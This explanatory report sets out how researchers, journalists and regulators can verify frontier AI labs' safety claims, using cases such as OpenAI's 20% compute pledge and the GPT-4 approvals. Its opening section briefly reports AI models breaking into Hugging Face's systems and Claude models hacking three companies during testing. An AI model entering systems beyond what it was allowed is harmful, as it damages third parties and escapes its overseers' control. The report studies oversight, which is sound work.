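# How outsiders can verify what frontier AI labs say about their safety decisions

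## What outsiders need to know about frontier labs, and who controls the evidence

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI systems at or near the current highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, so the list of frontier labs changes as the best systems improve. As of December 2026, the three leading companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose Google DeepMind division builds Gemini. xAI, probably Meta, and several Chinese developers are also within the one-year limit.

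Each of the three leading companies publishes a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a system reaches a given level of risk. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes its tests, risks and safeguards. These documents, like the companies' speeches and blog posts, contain many safety claims, which are statements about how risky a system is, what precautions surround it, or how the company decided to train, use or release it. Most of the records and people that could confirm or contradict those claims are inside the company.

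### The decisions at issue

Safety claims mostly concern five decisions, and the earliest is whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published a month earlier, explained why OpenAI was adjusting the pace of its own work. During a test, some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

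That second reason can make even a simple question hard for outsiders to answer. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework when it disclosed the evidence about Astra in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether events matched that expectation depends on what Astra could do and when staff first saw the signs, and those dates are in OpenAI's own records.

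A lab can also use a model internally before selling it, or instead of selling it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one such case. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. Rules for internal use tend to be looser than rules for release. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires its deployment safeguards to be found acceptable before outsiders get access, but not before internal use. For models that could automate AI research, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal uses.

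Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs often run with little safety testing and with safeguards missing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported his remarks alongside the companies' own admissions. OpenAI had said that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had said that its Claude models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. These admissions support Chan's claim about models being tested, but they are weaker evidence about how the labs run models in everyday internal work.

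Companies publish more about the decision to release a model than about any other. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months in addition to system cards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Risk Report differs from a system card in that it includes the company's reasons for going ahead.

Labs also decide how many people and how much computing power and time to give safety work, and these decisions are hard for outsiders to see. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have no staff list to consult, so they can't easily tell whether a team has kept its name but lost most of its people, or kept its people under another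 name.

The last decision is whether to report an incident. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, staff detect a possible incident, judge its severity, investigate, and then analyse whether the law requires them to tell anyone. So the company that had the incident makes the first judgement about whether it is reportable.

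### Who decides, and what they are likely to know

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on each covered release and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August.

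At Anthropic, by contrast, staff experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. But both must explicitly approve the report when a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' systems already pose similar dangers.

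Google has published less about who decides. The governance section of its framework is one short paragraph, which says responsibilities are "clearly defined" without naming who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, calls the section thin. A separate Google publication, the *Progress Report* (2026), says that a body called the Launch Review forum approves model releases. A council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term questions.

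Vagueness of this sort is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and they qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

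The published rules allow a rough guess at who knows what, although the guess needs checking in any particular case:

- Executives know why they decided as they did, including the commercial reasons, but probably met the technical evidence in summary.
- Members of an internal safety committee know what evidence reached them and what they advised. They may not know what happened to the advice.
- The staff who ran the tests know the results best, including any that dropped out of the summary, and were often not in the room for the decision.
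- Directors know what management told them, and when.

Anthropic has committed to sharing final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Many people could therefore attest to what the company knew about a risk, though far fewer would have seen how the executives weighed it.

### Access asymmetry

Outsiders cannot question these witnesses at will. Access asymmetry means that the people being studied decide what researchers may see and whom they may question. A frontier lab can choose the documents, the interviewees and the timing.

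Labs also choose what to redact from the documents they publish. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Some secrecy is plainly justified, and Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, accept that many details should stay confidential. But readers cannot tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that covers a weak argument. Anthropic's remedy is to show a nearly complete version to external reviewers, who may publish their disagreements and comment on the redactions. This is a real concession, but the company picks the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. It must arrange a full review only if a model can automate AI research to a set degree and the redactions are significant, or if the Trust asks for one.

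A lab can control the evidence just as effectively by choosing whom outsiders interview. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its safety work from within, under protocols that cover the scope of the work, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, the CEO, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

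A company can also limit whom outsiders hear from without refusing any request, if its staff come to think that talking is dangerous. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of their dismissal in 2026 had left former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety there, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, an outsider who interviews willing OpenAI employees will hear from an unrepresentative group, even if each one talks freely.

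Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment based on non-public information takes place and whether its results are published. At Anthropic, formal reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, ordinarily after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The company then asks for public comments within 30 days. It has said it will try to move the review earlier. For now, the executives have usually made their decision before the reviewers see the report, so a reviewer who finds a serious flaw can only correct the public record and perhaps affect the next decision.

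### What a researcher, a journalist and a regulator can do

Academic researchers usually depend on the company's consent. The company can refuse, or it can agree to interviews or hand over documents on terms such as confidentiality, approval of quotations or review before publication. Most outside technical assessors depend on consent in much the same way, though they may see far more. They get access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

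A journalist can ask for the same official interviews, but can also use leaked documents and talk to employees who speak without permission, so the company doesn't choose all the witnesses. These sources select themselves, though, often because they are worried or aggrieved, and they take most of the risk. A leak also may not settle the matter. After the Financial Times reported on the preparedness team and OpenAI issued a denial, readers had two incompatible accounts and no way to choose between them.

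Only regulators can compel a company to produce evidence, and only in some cases. Their powers are recent and vary from place to place. California, for instance, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. This uncertainty matters a great deal because the frameworks they scored are vague.

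Researchers, journalists and regulators use one another's work. A researcher can analyse documents that a journalist has published, and a regulator can open a case because of a news story. OpenAI lists regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident.

### Checking a model and checking a company

Much outside work on AI safety consists of testing models, which doesn't show how a company made its decisions. Suppose a lab states that its new model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that its safety committee confirmed this before release. Testers with enough access can probe the first claim by trying to get such help from the model. Checking the second requires evidence of who met, when, and what they had read, which testing cannot provide. That evidence wouldn't establish that the model is safe, because a committee can follow its procedure perfectly and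 still approve a dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one part as if it were the whole, which they call an abstraction error. A model can do harm without being released to the public, so tests of the released product may miss the risk. Chan similarly suspected that the labs' own evaluations had not represented the settings in which the models had run. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as the models, and they grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

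Evidence about decisions comes from records and from people. An elite interview is a research interview with someone chosen for their role in a decision or direct knowledge of it. At a frontier lab, that could be the chief executive or an engineer who ran the decisive test. Such people can explain reasons that nobody wrote down, but they usually have an interest in how the decision is portrayed.

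Outsiders therefore need to triangulate, which means checking one account against sources of a different origin or kind, such as a director's recollection against the minutes of the meeting. This works only as far as the sources are independent. If an executive and a press officer both rely on the same internal memo, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the memo.

### Who needs the answer

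The public has the clearest interest, because people who never chose to deal with a frontier lab bear part of the risk from its systems. They have little ability to examine or contest the lab's decisions, and they are increasingly asked to take the company's word about its own conduct.

For investors and insurers, part of the problem is pricing risk. Some insurers exclude AI harms from coverage because they cannot estimate them. Brundage and colleagues also describe a problem seen in other markets. A careful developer pays for precautions, while a careless one makes the same claims and spends less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart reward the careless one. If outsiders could verify the claims, the careful developer could use its precautions as a selling point.

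A lab's own directors need outside help despite their formal powers, because they see mostly what management sends them. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but will do so only if it learns enough about it in time. Anthropic's directors ordinarily receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. Anthropic has created another way for information to reach the board. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and when a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

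## Turning a safety claim into statements that can be checked

Most safety claims are too vague to test as stated, which is a problem both for a director who can demand documents and for a journalist who can only ask for them. One example is the claim that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Nobody can tell whether the company kept that promise without knowing what total the fifth refers to, what period it covers, and which research counts. The first step is therefore to rewrite the claim as several narrow statements, each of which a record or a witness could contradict.

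### The procedure

The checker first saves a copy of the company's exact words, with the speaker and the date, because web pages change. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, describes an example. In May 2019 Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman had run, announced in a blog post that he was becoming chairman. A few months later someone edited the post to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and later removed that sentence too, so a reader who saw only the final version would not know there had been a claim to check.

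The checker then needs to split compound claims, for example by separating a statement about a committee's review from one about the model's safety, and sort the resulting statements by type. A statement's type determines what evidence could support or refute it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The company will spend a set share of its computing power on safety research | Budgets below the promised amount at the promised date |
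| Past event | The legal department cleared a model to skip a review | The lawyer's own denial, or a message that contradicts it |
| Procedure followed | A safety committee approved a feature before launch | Committee records with no approval, or with a later date |
| Property of a model | The model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon | A tester who gets that help from it |
| Intention | Executives mean to put safety ahead of sales | A run of decisions the other way, though rarely any single fact |

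For each statement, the checker writes down four answers before looking at any evidence:

- who would know whether it is true, given their job at the time
- what record the event or decision should have left, such as a budget, minutes or a message
- who holds that record, and whether anyone outside the company has a copy
- what the checker would expect to find if the statement were false

The checker should decide what would count against a statement before opening the documents, because someone who opens them first can read almost any of them as support. If the checker cannot think of anything that would count against it, the statement probably expresses an intention, and the write-up should present it as one.

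Companies sometimes respond to a claim about past events with a statement of intent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) recounts an exchange from May 2024. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team, wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" (the chips and running time needed to train and operate AI models). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. Budget records could confirm or refute Leike's claim. The executives' reply stated an intention and did not contradict him.

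### The 20% compute pledge

OpenAI set up Leike's team, Superalignment, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI worded its commitment of compute to this work in two ways. Near the top, it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it committed the same 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

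Those words can be read in several ways. The 20 per cent applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the company didn't say how much that was. The compute was to be used over four years, with no yearly schedule, and might have been meant for the team or for anyone at OpenAI who worked on the problem. The South China Morning Post added to the ambiguity by reporting that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Without "to date", a reader could take this as a fifth of everything the company would acquire until 2027, which would be a far larger promise.

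The people who worked on the project didn't know which reading applied either. One of Kahn's sources said managers never told them whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

How much compute the team received is in dispute. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The magazine noted that OpenAI disputes this, but the brief denial follows a sentence about better hardware going to profitable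 work, so it isn't clear whether the company disputes the percentages, the claims about hardware, or both.

To see how much the interpretation matters, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the team received 1 or 2 units in its first year.

| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Would 1 or 2 units fall short? |
|---|---|---|
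| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year for four years | 20 units | Yes, by a factor of ten or more |
| 20% of one year's worth, spread evenly over four years | 5 units | Yes |
| The same total, with most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 units | No |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20 units, or more if the company grows | Yes, by a factor of ten or more |

The example assumes that OpenAI's total compute stayed constant. OpenAI had pledged a share of its July 2023 compute, but The New Yorker's sources gave a share of "the company's compute", which presumably means the total at the time. If the total had grown to two and a half times its July 2023 level, a 2% share would be 5 units, enough to satisfy the even-spread reading. If it had grown fivefold, a 1% share would be enough. Kahn's sources used the July 2023 baseline, but OpenAI could still have met the pledge on the even-spread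 reading if their statement is true, because 5 units is also nowhere near 20% of 100.

So the accusation is strongest if OpenAI promised 20% every year, which is probably how most people understood the announcement. If most of the compute could come in the fourth year, the deadline is July 2027 and OpenAI could technically still meet it, perhaps by counting work that other teams have done. If OpenAI's total compute is now ten times what it was in July 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the current total.

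But this defence is hard to believe. A plan to save most of the compute for the fourth year would have needed a team, and OpenAI disbanded this one within a year. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, at least one senior executive didn't have a delayed schedule in mind.

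The four questions have fairly specific answers in this case. Kahn named two executives who would know. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so there should be a series of budgets, along with the team's requests for extra capacity and the replies. OpenAI holds all of these records. If the company had broken the pledge, an outsider with access would expect to find small allocations and many refusals. If it had kept the pledge through other teams, usage records sorted by project would show alignment work elsewhere in the company. An outsider who asked only for the Superalignment team's budget would miss that work, and one who counted chips without asking about their age would overstate the team's compute.

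Whether OpenAI kept the pledge and whether it intended to keep it are separate questions. Leike told The New Yorker that the announcement was "a pretty effective retention tool". He was describing its effect on staff and may have been guessing at the motive. A July 2023 budget forecast with no line for the 20% would be much better evidence of what executives intended.

### The GPT-4 approvals

The GPT-4 case concerns a claim that OpenAI had followed a procedure. In December 2022, Altman assured the company's board that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Helen Toner, a board member who specialised in AI policy, requested the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved all of the features.

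Two detailed versions have been published. One is from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, in a book on Altman that her newspaper excerpted. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Altman said that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The New Yorker's version refers to "a variety of features" without giving a total, and identifies two that lacked approval, one that let users fine-tune the model for specific tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant.

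The two accounts are consistent, since approval of one of the three features would leave two unapproved, and The New Yorker names two. But a careful checker would note which account supports each detail. The total of three and Microsoft's role come from Hagey, while the names of the unapproved features and Toner's request for documents come from The New Yorker. Both accounts may also rest largely on Toner's memory, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

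Altman's assurance can be split into one statement for each feature, that the committee had approved it by the date of the board meeting. The committee's members and the staff who submitted the feature would know whether that was true. There should be a dated record of each decision, and Microsoft may hold a copy because the committee was a joint one. If a statement were false, the record would be missing or would carry a later date. An approval dated a week after the meeting would suggest that Altman spoke too soon. His assurance would be harder to explain if nobody had ever submitted the feature.

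The accounts don't show whether Altman knew his assurance was wrong. He might have misread a briefing or mistaken a pending approval for a final one. Finding out would require a record of what staff told him before the meeting.

Toner made a broader accusation in public in 2024, after she had left the board. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes her saying on a podcast that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". OpenAI replied that an independent review had concluded that product safety was not the reason the board dismissed him in November 2023. That may be true, but it concerns the directors' motives. In that reply, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied Toner's claim about what Altman had told them.

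Checking only the statements a lab makes can miss what it leaves out. As McCauley, another director, left the December meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about a "breach" in India. According to The New Yorker, Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. Hagey writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The accounts differ on the product and on whether it was tested or released, and a checker would have to settle both points before asking for a record. The directors could have found the problem by asking which reviews the procedure required that quarter and then asking for the result of each one, but not by checking what Altman had told them.

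How much an approval shows about safety also depends on how carefully the committee reviews features. Toner testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). Even a complete set of approvals from late 2022 would therefore have been only modest evidence that the features were safe.

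### The GPT-4 Turbo message

A year later, Murati checked a similar claim with one message. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her that the model did not need to go through the safety board, citing the legal department. She asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, on Slack, and he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". The New Yorker reported the exchange after seeing memos in which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, described it to other directors. Sutskever confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had written a memo of this kind, as Fortune (2026) reported.

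Murati has since given her account under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No". She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Peters does not name the model, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

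The story is often told as one accusation, but it contains four statements, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model. Murati testified to this, and Sutskever's memo agrees with her, though he may have had it from her.
- The legal department had in fact done so. Kwon headed the department, and his message is strong evidence that it had not.
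- The model skipped the safety board. Murati testified that she made sure it went through.
- Altman knew that what he said was false. Kwon's message does not show this, since he wrote only that he was confused about where Altman had got the idea.

Retellings tend to merge these. In *OpenAI #12*, which draws on Hagey's article, the blogger thezvi calls the false statement about the lawyers unacceptable but the decision not to go through the board "not crazy". The second judgment assumes that the model skipped the review, which Murati's later testimony contradicts. Anyone who checked only whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the board would have found that it did, and might have concluded that there was no problem.

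Thezvi also notes that Sutskever's evidence consisted largely of screenshots from Murati's Slack, so Hagey's article, the memos and the court testimony all draw largely on her. Kwon's reply is valuable because it came from someone else, at the time, in answer to a direct question. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". Murati herself described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Altman has defended his honesty in general terms. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he said "I believe so" when a lawyer cross-examining him at the trial asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

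Murati could send that message because she was a senior executive. An outsider would have had to know the exchange existed and then wait for a leak or a lawsuit.

### Checking a claim against the public record

Outsiders can do one part of the work without anyone's permission, which is to compare a company's claims with what it has already published.

Safety frameworks are a good place to start because companies revise them, and old versions usually survive in archives. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from two companies. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was AI that substantially accelerated research compared with 2020–2024 rates, for example by doubling the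 pace. The next version changed the baseline to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

After edits like these, an outsider can no longer catch the company breaking the commitment. Someone could try to measure whether research had doubled in speed since 2024, but "historical rates" could mean almost anything. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its published text while tightening its internal practice, and that outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the change. When Anthropic removed the promise to pause development unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it did explain why, so readers know what changed and can disagree with its reasons.

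According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A checker should therefore use the version of the framework in force when the decision was made, and look for edits made shortly before or after.

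xAI's revisions show why the dates matter. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without them. A reporter can cite both documents and ask xAI whether it removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The sequence doesn't prove that it did, and a draft is not a binding rule.

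Another simple check is whether the company published a system card at all. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. When a card does exist, the company's framework may specify what it should contain. For major deployments, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked category of risk and its reasons for deploying the model. An outsider can compare a card with that list in an afternoon, but cannot tell from the card whether the company ran the tests as described or left some out, because only the company observed them.

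Voluntary disclosures are more persuasive as evidence that an incident happened, since a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own model. Outsiders could reasonably accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements in 2026 that their models had entered other companies' systems. The companies' explanations of the causes deserve more doubt, as do their assurances that an incident was isolated. A short list of incidents is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a careful company or from one that detects little or doesn't report what it finds. Apparently nobody told OpenAI's own directors about the India episode until an employee spoke up.

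Securities filings are useful because executives and lawyers usually take more care over them than over blog posts. Alphabet and Meta file regularly as listed companies, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public when The New Yorker published its investigation. But filings can be wrong. Y Combinator's blog post at one point stated that Altman no longer held any formal position there, but a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as its chairman in 2021. Altman says he did not know about this until much later. At least one of the two documents was inaccurate, and a checker would have needed a third source, such as Y Combinator's appointment records, to find out which.

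### What disclosure scores measure

Several groups have done this reading systematically and turned the results into scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores how much developers reveal about their models. Two other comparisons deal more directly with safety.

| Comparison | What it covers | How it scores | Results |
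|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, lowest 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas | Seven experts grade the evidence from A to F, with no fixed weights | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail |
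| Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Disclosure by 13 developers | 100 transparency indicators | Mean score 41; IBM highest |

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. They gave no points for a topic that a company did not mention, full marks for exemplary treatment, and a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered much broader evidence, including benchmark results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire. Its experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

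The different methods can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about how harm might occur and about monitoring after release. The institute graded Google DeepMind well above Meta. These results are compatible because Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written frameworks, while the institute's grades reflect experts' impressions of the companies, but reporting either result as a safety ranking would be misleading.

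Changes in scores over time need the same care. The mean transparency score that Stanford CRFM gave companies fell by 17 points in a year, but some of the drop may reflect changes in the scoring rather than greater secrecy. The group had revised its indicators, made several of them stricter, and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which it had never scored before. IBM's first place also shows that a company can be very open about its models without building any of the most capable ones.

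None of these scores measures conduct, although the institute's comes closest because it includes tests that outsiders run on released models. But its information-sharing grade partly depends on whether a company filled in the institute's own questionnaire, which five of the nine did. The institute states that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", so an outsider checking a safety claim still needs to test that assumption.

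Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would score a company too low if it had strong practices but documented them poorly, and too high if it wrote detailed commitments and ignored them. They recorded whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for setting a danger threshold that was far too lenient. G42, an Emirati company outside the leading group, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers suggest that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

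OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would probably have scored well on a disclosure index because it gave a percentage, a time period, two named leaders and a public explanation of the danger. A scorer reading it that July could not have known about the refused requests for chips, most of which had not happened yet.

The notes behind a score are often more useful to an outsider than the score. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of 780 company-criterion pairs. Where a quotation contains a definite commitment, a checker already has its wording and can begin asking who would know whether the company kept it.

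## Agreeing terms of access, and how the terms can bias the findings

Once outsiders know who could confirm a safety claim and which record could contradict it, they still need access to those people and records. At a frontier lab, that usually means asking the company, which will set terms of access. Some terms let the company block an inconvenient finding. Others let outsiders publish anything but make them unlikely to reach an inconvenient finding, and these terms are easier to overlook.

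### The usual terms

| What the company wants | What it can distort | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| A confidentiality agreement | The outsider may have to leave out a finding, even one that another source also supplied | A list of protected subjects, an end date, and freedom to use anything learned elsewhere |
| Approval of quotations | Executives can delete admissions and keep reassurances | A chance to correct factual errors, with the author deciding |
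| Review before publication | The company can delay the work, press for softer conclusions or prepare its own version of the results | Written comments by a fixed date, limited to accuracy, security and privacy |
| A press officer in the room | Staff may avoid criticising the company | Private interviews, and permission for staff to get in touch later |
| Interviewees of its own choosing | Disagreement among staff may not show up | A random draw, or everyone who held a particular role |
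| To provide funding or free use of its models | The outsider may avoid topics that could end the support | Money from elsewhere, or support that the company cannot withdraw midway |

Some of these requests are reasonable. For example, a lab has good reason to keep a method of bypassing its safeguards from being published. But an agreement that covers "all non-public information" could stop a journalist from publishing something a former employee told her a month before she signed it.

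Researchers can also get better evidence by giving up some control. *Interviewing policymaker elites* (Cairney, Williams and Head, 2026) notes that senior officials may say more if the researcher agrees not to record them, but then nobody else can check the analysis against a transcript. That may be acceptable for background, but not when the exact words are the evidence. Kwon's Slack reply about GPT-4 Turbo, for example, would probably have been left out if quotations had needed approval.

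There is less evidence about press officers. *Sad But True* (2012), an item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, drew on a survey of reporters to argue that most US federal press offices shadow their employees' interviews. This suggests the practice is common, but doesn't measure how much it changes people's answers.

### When the company picks the witnesses

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them have serious concerns about its safety decisions. A researcher asks for ten interviews, and the lab picks ten people from the other 700. All ten speak honestly, and none mentions a serious concern.

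If the researcher treats the ten interviewees chosen by the company as a random sample, and none of them is concerned, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 26% of staff are concerned. The true figure is 30%. A random ten would have included three concerned people on average, and at least one about 97% of the time. The company's method guaranteed that there would be none, and would have done so even if 990 of the 1,000 employees were concerned, as long as the company could find the ten who weren't. The interviews therefore show only that at least ten employees are unconcerned. The researcher would learn nothing more about the rest of the staff from another twenty interviews on the same terms.

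A company can bias the findings without acting in bad faith. A press office that looks for people who enjoy explaining the company's work will tend to pass over its critics.

A random sample from a staff list would be much better for learning what employees think in general. To learn about a particular decision, the researcher should ask to see everyone who took part, such as the members of the safety committee and the staff who ran the tests, because most of the 1,000 would know nothing about it. At Anthropic, the 200 or more employees who are due to receive unredacted Risk Reports would be a useful group to sample.

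People can still refuse to talk. If half of the concerned staff refuse and everyone else agrees, concerned staff make up only about 18% of the willing group, and a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in seven. The researcher should therefore record how many people declined.

### The Meta election studies

Companies can influence findings even when the written terms are good. The best-documented case is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which Meta, the owner of both platforms, conducted with outside academics. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Meta paid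 for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted dozens of interviews, and read drafts and governing documents. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy in his 2023 Science article, "Independence by permission", but argued that the project should not be a model for others. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

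Meta kept the raw data, which was part of the problem. The academics could inspect code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not explore the data on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. They could study only changes such as replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

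The academics also needed to know what to ask. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one exchange that fitted this. Meta had told a team that it could not have data on who followed whom. After Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, and mentioned that another team was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

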